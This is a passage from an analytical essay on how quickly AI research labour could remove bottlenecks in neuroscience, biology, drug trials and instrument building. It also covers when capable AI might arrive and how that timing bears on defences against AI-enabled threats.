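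Another group, at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated the whole fly brain using the FlyWire connections. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons involved in feeding. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced a grooming response. However, Schons notes that most of the simulated brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

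A model's size is even weaker evidence of whether it is right. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. They had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from brain scans in which each point covers a cube three millimetres wide. After they tuned the model to one person's scans, its activity correlated at 0.75 with the signals measured across the cortex. A model with largely guessed wiring can evidently reproduce coarse measurements quite well, so such a match is weak evidence that the model works like a brain.

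Better evidence would come from recording the activity of individual neurons and then mapping the same brain. The MICrONS team did this for about 75,000 neurons in a mouse, recording them while it watched videos. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain, and are usually too slow to catch individual pulses. In mice, the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, because light and electrodes can't reach every neuron in a large living brain.

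AI workers could fit models to existing recordings and probably learn much more from them. But many sets of parameter values may fit the same recording, as with the protein whose production and breakdown rates nobody could separate. To tell these sets apart, researchers need to run experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. Such experiments are most practical in worms, fish and flies, where they might also reveal general rules for predicting neural activity from brain structure.

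Schons expects a convincing model of a fly or fish brain in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human brain in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls the mouse and human forecasts optimistic, and says the human model could come 20 to 50 years later. The budget for the human model is below his estimate for a human brain map at today's prices, so it relies on mapping becoming much cheaper. He doubts that AI will shorten the whole process as much as it shortens single steps, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of many steps.

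He also expects the first human model to combine data from many people, so it would not represent any particular person. That might be enough to study how brains work in general. But Dickson asked for the starting conditions for a model of a living person, and it wouldn't supply those, because researchers have to slice up or dissolve a brain to map it.

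## Whether AI labour can remove the bottlenecks, and how soon

Most of the calculations so far assume that people keep using the same instruments, data and procedures. A very large AI workforce could spend some of its time developing alternatives to these, such as a cheaper microscope or an experiment that doesn't need mice. If it succeeded quickly, Dickson's third premise would fail even in fields where labour is a minor bottleneck today.

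### Amodei's forecast for biology

The best-known version of this argument is in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a definition he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run.

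Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence would help with a task if nothing else changed. For example, more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can keep the returns low: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first, but thinks it will find ways around many of them over time, for instance by building tools that collect the missing data.

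He forecasts that such AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. He estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He thinks the discoveries would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

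Even if Amodei is right that AI could speed up the big discoveries in biology tenfold, overall progress also depends on how fast the rest of the field moves. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 times. Amodei believes that most other progress follows from the big discoveries, which would bring the overall speedup closer to tenfold, but a new tool can take years to spread through a field.

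Some of his evidence fits his AI better than it fits Dickson's. He points out that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests unusual skill matters. If so, thousands of merely competent experts might not make many of them. But he notes that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Extra experts with time to follow up neglected findings might have shortened that delay, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

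Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are consistent because some experiments must be done in sequence, while separate discoveries can be pursued in parallel. Suppose a discovery takes five rounds of animal experiments, each of which lasts three months and depends on the one before. All five rounds take at least 15 months, but with enough laboratories, a thousand teams could make a thousand such discoveries in the same 15 months.

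He also agrees with Dickson about some of the hardest cases. He isn't sure that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's, because the field lacks data, and he thinks AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. He expects copying a human brain into software to take longer than his 5 to 10 years, so his forecast doesn't include the complete model of a person that Dickson thought some guarantees would need.

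### Choosing better experiments

AI workers could start immediately on work that needs no new equipment. They could read all the relevant research before anyone orders mice for an experiment, and get more out of existing data, as physicists have done in their search for pairs of Higgs bosons.

One company used AI to look for a treatment for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and reported having a drug candidate after 18 months, according to Hebenstreit and colleagues. This usually takes at least five to six years. But Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in America or Europe. If the regulatory process still takes that long, the total time falls from 12–14 years to 8.5–9.5, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

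Choosing the next experiment well also depends on understanding the last one. The blogger cpwalker reports in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (2026) that statements by Kosmos, an autonomous research system from October 2025, were accurate 85% of the time when it analysed data but only 58% of the time when it interpreted what the results meant together. Newer systems probably do better, but a wrong interpretation can lead to months of useless laboratory work, so people will want to check this step for a while.

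### Robots at the bench

AI can plan a robot's experiments, write its software and look for faults overnight, but people still have to buy and install the robot. Robots can greatly speed up repetitive tasks. One system picks 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate.

Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a projection for automated materials research in which robotics alone doubles the pace, running continuously multiplies it by 2 or 3, and choosing experiments better multiplies it by 5 to 20. Nobody has confirmed these figures in a whole project, but if they are right, robots contribute the least, and a laboratory that can't afford them could still get much of the benefit.

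The robots are also a poor fit for research that often changes direction, and they are hard to fix remotely. A small project may never recover the cost of setting them up. One of the eight researchers in the same study said the expense required "phenomenal trust in results".

Much bench skill is also unwritten. The scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed judge by feel whether they are handling a fusion fuel capsule correctly, which an AI can't learn to do from papers or video. They wanted AI to monitor experiments and organise the laboratory's knowledge, but neither would increase the laboratory's capacity for skilled manual work.

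OpenAI and Ginkgo could run 36,000 experiments in six months because the laboratory already existed. Data centres give a rough idea of how long it takes to build one. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026), that data centres take a year or two to build out, though the data-centre industry has far more money than biology does. A laboratory made from existing machines might take about as long, but one that needs new kinds of robot would take longer.

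### Cheaper instruments

If microscopes are scarce, AI workers could try to design one that costs a tenth as much. Past efforts of this kind suggest that the gain could be large but slow to arrive. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, but this took a couple of decades. Researchers first published the method of swelling brain tissue in a gel in 2015, and eleven years later nobody has used it to map a whole mammalian brain.

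These delays include years in which few people were working on the problem, so more labour would probably shorten them. But more labour can't remove the time spent building and testing prototypes. Suppose a new microscope goes through five prototypes, and each takes two months to design and four months to build and test. The project takes 30 months, and would still take 20 if AI made the design instantaneous. To shorten it much further, the designers would have to use fewer prototypes, perhaps by simulating the optics first, or test several versions at once.

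Much of brain mapping's recent progress came from software, which avoids this problem. PATHFINDER cut human proofreading about 80-fold without a new microscope. AI labour will probably make its earliest gains where the main weakness of an instrument is how its data are processed.

### Simulation instead of experiments

Amodei expects AI simulation or analysis to soon replace many steps in drug testing. His examples include predicting whether a drug is poisonous, which could make tests on several animal species unnecessary, and choosing the right dose. He also suggests "synthetic control arms", in which researchers compare treated patients with a model or with past records instead of recruiting an untreated group.

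Suppose a trial needs 200 treated and 200 untreated patients, recruits them over 24 months and follows the last of them for another 12. If records of past patients replace the untreated group, recruitment takes 12 months and the whole trial takes 24 instead of 36, making it 1.5 times as fast. Further improvements in the model can't shorten the year of follow-up. Using records also makes the comparison less reliable, because past patients may differ from present ones in ways the records don't show.

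Researchers have to compare such a method with ordinary trials before anyone relies on it. Some comparisons can use finished trials, and AI could do those quickly if companies released the data. Researchers studying slow processes may have to wait. Amodei concedes that if AI did double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then. A blood marker of ageing would give an answer sooner, but researchers would first have to show that changing it makes people live longer.

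### Rules and review

People can remove years of procedure when they agree that something is urgent. By Amodei's account, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, about ten times as fast as the usual seven to eight years. He thinks two months would have been enough. But he told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the vaccine to everyone, since the doses still had to be made and stored in freezers.

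Better drugs would shorten some trials under the existing rules. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients for an equally clear result, by the same square-root rule that applies to particle collisions. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. However, Patel points out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work at all, and researchers often can't tell in advance whether a drug will work.

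More candidates could also lengthen the wait. If an agency can review 100 applications a year and receives 1,000, its backlog grows by nine years of work every year. Amodei warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept from a simulation. AI could check applications for errors, but officials would still have to be responsible for the decision.

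Universities and journals could change more easily, because they don't need new equipment to shorten their delays. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a paper that is already public as a preprint takes another 199 days to appear in a journal. ARIA changed course after only a conversation among colleagues and a call to the chief executive. An ethics board or drug regulator has to convince far more people to do the same, and can do more harm if it is wrong.

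### Adoption

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight researchers, and six called the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools a major or crucial limit. Yet many scientists have adopted AI quickly for desk work. At least five of the twelve people Hou and colleagues interviewed used it every day.

Whether AI labour removes bottlenecks depends on which problems it is used for. cpwalker cites a study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, which found that scientists who use AI methods publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference. The study also found that the range of topics shrank by about 5% as researchers moved towards questions with plenty of data. If AI workers follow the same incentives, much of the extra labour will go to problems that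 already have plenty of data, and the shortages elsewhere will remain.

Most software makers still don't use formal verification, although Dalrymple says that DARPA, the US military's research agency, proved a decade ago that it can make software meaningfully secure. Cost is part of the reason, so cheap AI proofs should help. Large companies will probably still adopt it later than small ones. Amodei says they adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. That delay is still much shorter than the time it takes to build most scientific instruments.

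### When capable AI might arrive

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and said he had a hunch it would take one or two years. In June he wrote that it was likely if existing trends continued for only another year or two. His remaining technical doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check. One of his examples is a discovery like CRISPR, and his biology forecast depends on discoveries of that kind.

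Patel was less convinced and asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if its chief executive expected this so soon. Amodei replied that if the company bought for the fastest case and was wrong by even a year, it could go bankrupt. This is a sensible reason, but it means the company's spending allows for a longer wait than his own guess.

METR's measurements give a rough check on the fast view. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the length of task that AI completes half the time (the 50% time horizon) doubled about every four months. If that continued, AI would succeed at half of month-long tasks by mid-2027 and half of three-month tasks by early 2028. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, so AI would probably reach these levels later in open-ended research.

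cpwalker takes the slower view that AI is unlikely to automate the deepest kinds of science any time soon, because nobody has a cheap way to score the judgement they require. The argument is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it may already be out of date. The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in the spring of 2026 that purely AI-driven solutions to one well-known set of problems had stalled. In October, OpenAI released its 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, so the stall probably didn't last, although some of those results may contain errors.

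Forecasts differ widely by field. Omohundro's expert contacts correctly expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Viren Jain, who helped lead Google's mapping of a fragment of human cortex, said in 2024 that a map of a whole human brain was unlikely in the next few decades. Schons's forecast of a human brain model in the late 2040s is optimistic by comparison.

The table adds the delays to two possible dates. Early 2028 is the later end of Amodei's hunch, and 2036 is the end of the ten-year period to which he gives a 90% probability.

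| What has to happen once capable AI exists | Delay | If it arrives in early 2028 | If it arrives in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing existing data | Weeks or months | 2028 | 2036 |
| Building an automated laboratory from existing machines | 1–2 years or more | 2029–2030 or later | 2037–2038 or later |
| Getting a new drug through today's trials and approvals | 7–8 years | 2035–2036 | 2043–2044 |
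| Taking a new imaging method from invention to a whole mouse brain | 11 years or more at the past pace | 2039 or later | 2047 or later |

If "near term" means by the end of 2031, only the first two rows of the table fit that window, and only if AI arrives early. Even then, the last two delays would have to shrink by at least half to fit. The table leaves out proof-writing because AI already does it well.

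People can do some of the slow work before capable AI arrives, such as building laboratories, collecting data and agreeing on standards for simulations. If a laboratory takes two years to build and capable AI is two years away, starting today removes the wait. The risk is fairly low, since human scientists could use the laboratory if the AI came late.

### Too late for what?

Dickson concluded that AI help would come too late. Disinformation is already here, so every year without a defence matters. But AI advanced enough to let somebody design a virus would probably arrive at about the same time as AI that could help with the defence, so a later arrival would delay both the attack and the defence.

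In that case, people are exposed for as long as the defence takes to build, minus any head start. If the defence takes three years and work on it starts two years before the AI arrives, people are exposed for one year, whether the AI arrives in 2028 or 2036. They could be exposed for longer, because attackers don't wait for regulators and may need less capable AI than defenders do.

How long the defence takes depends mostly on how strong a guarantee people demand. A verified firewall needs no model of biology, and today's AI can already write many of the proofs. Dalrymple moved ARIA's programme in this direction partly because he expected AI to change society sooner and wanted results in time. A DNA synthesiser that refuses unsigned sequences needs a tamper-resistant machine and an office that decides what to sign, which mainly take engineering and money. If Dickson asks for proof that any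 given sequence is harmless to people, biology would have to advance first, and none of the forecasts above gives a date for that.

The same is true of disinformation. Software could prove which camera took a photograph, but as Dickson says, a genuine photograph can still mislead people when somebody presents it out of context. Getting AI sooner wouldn't help until people agreed on what counts as misleading.

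Even a finished guarantee protects nobody until people replace their existing machines. Omohundro accepted this in his reply to Dickson and expected a very difficult transition, with possible loss of life, while older systems not designed for verification remained open to attack.
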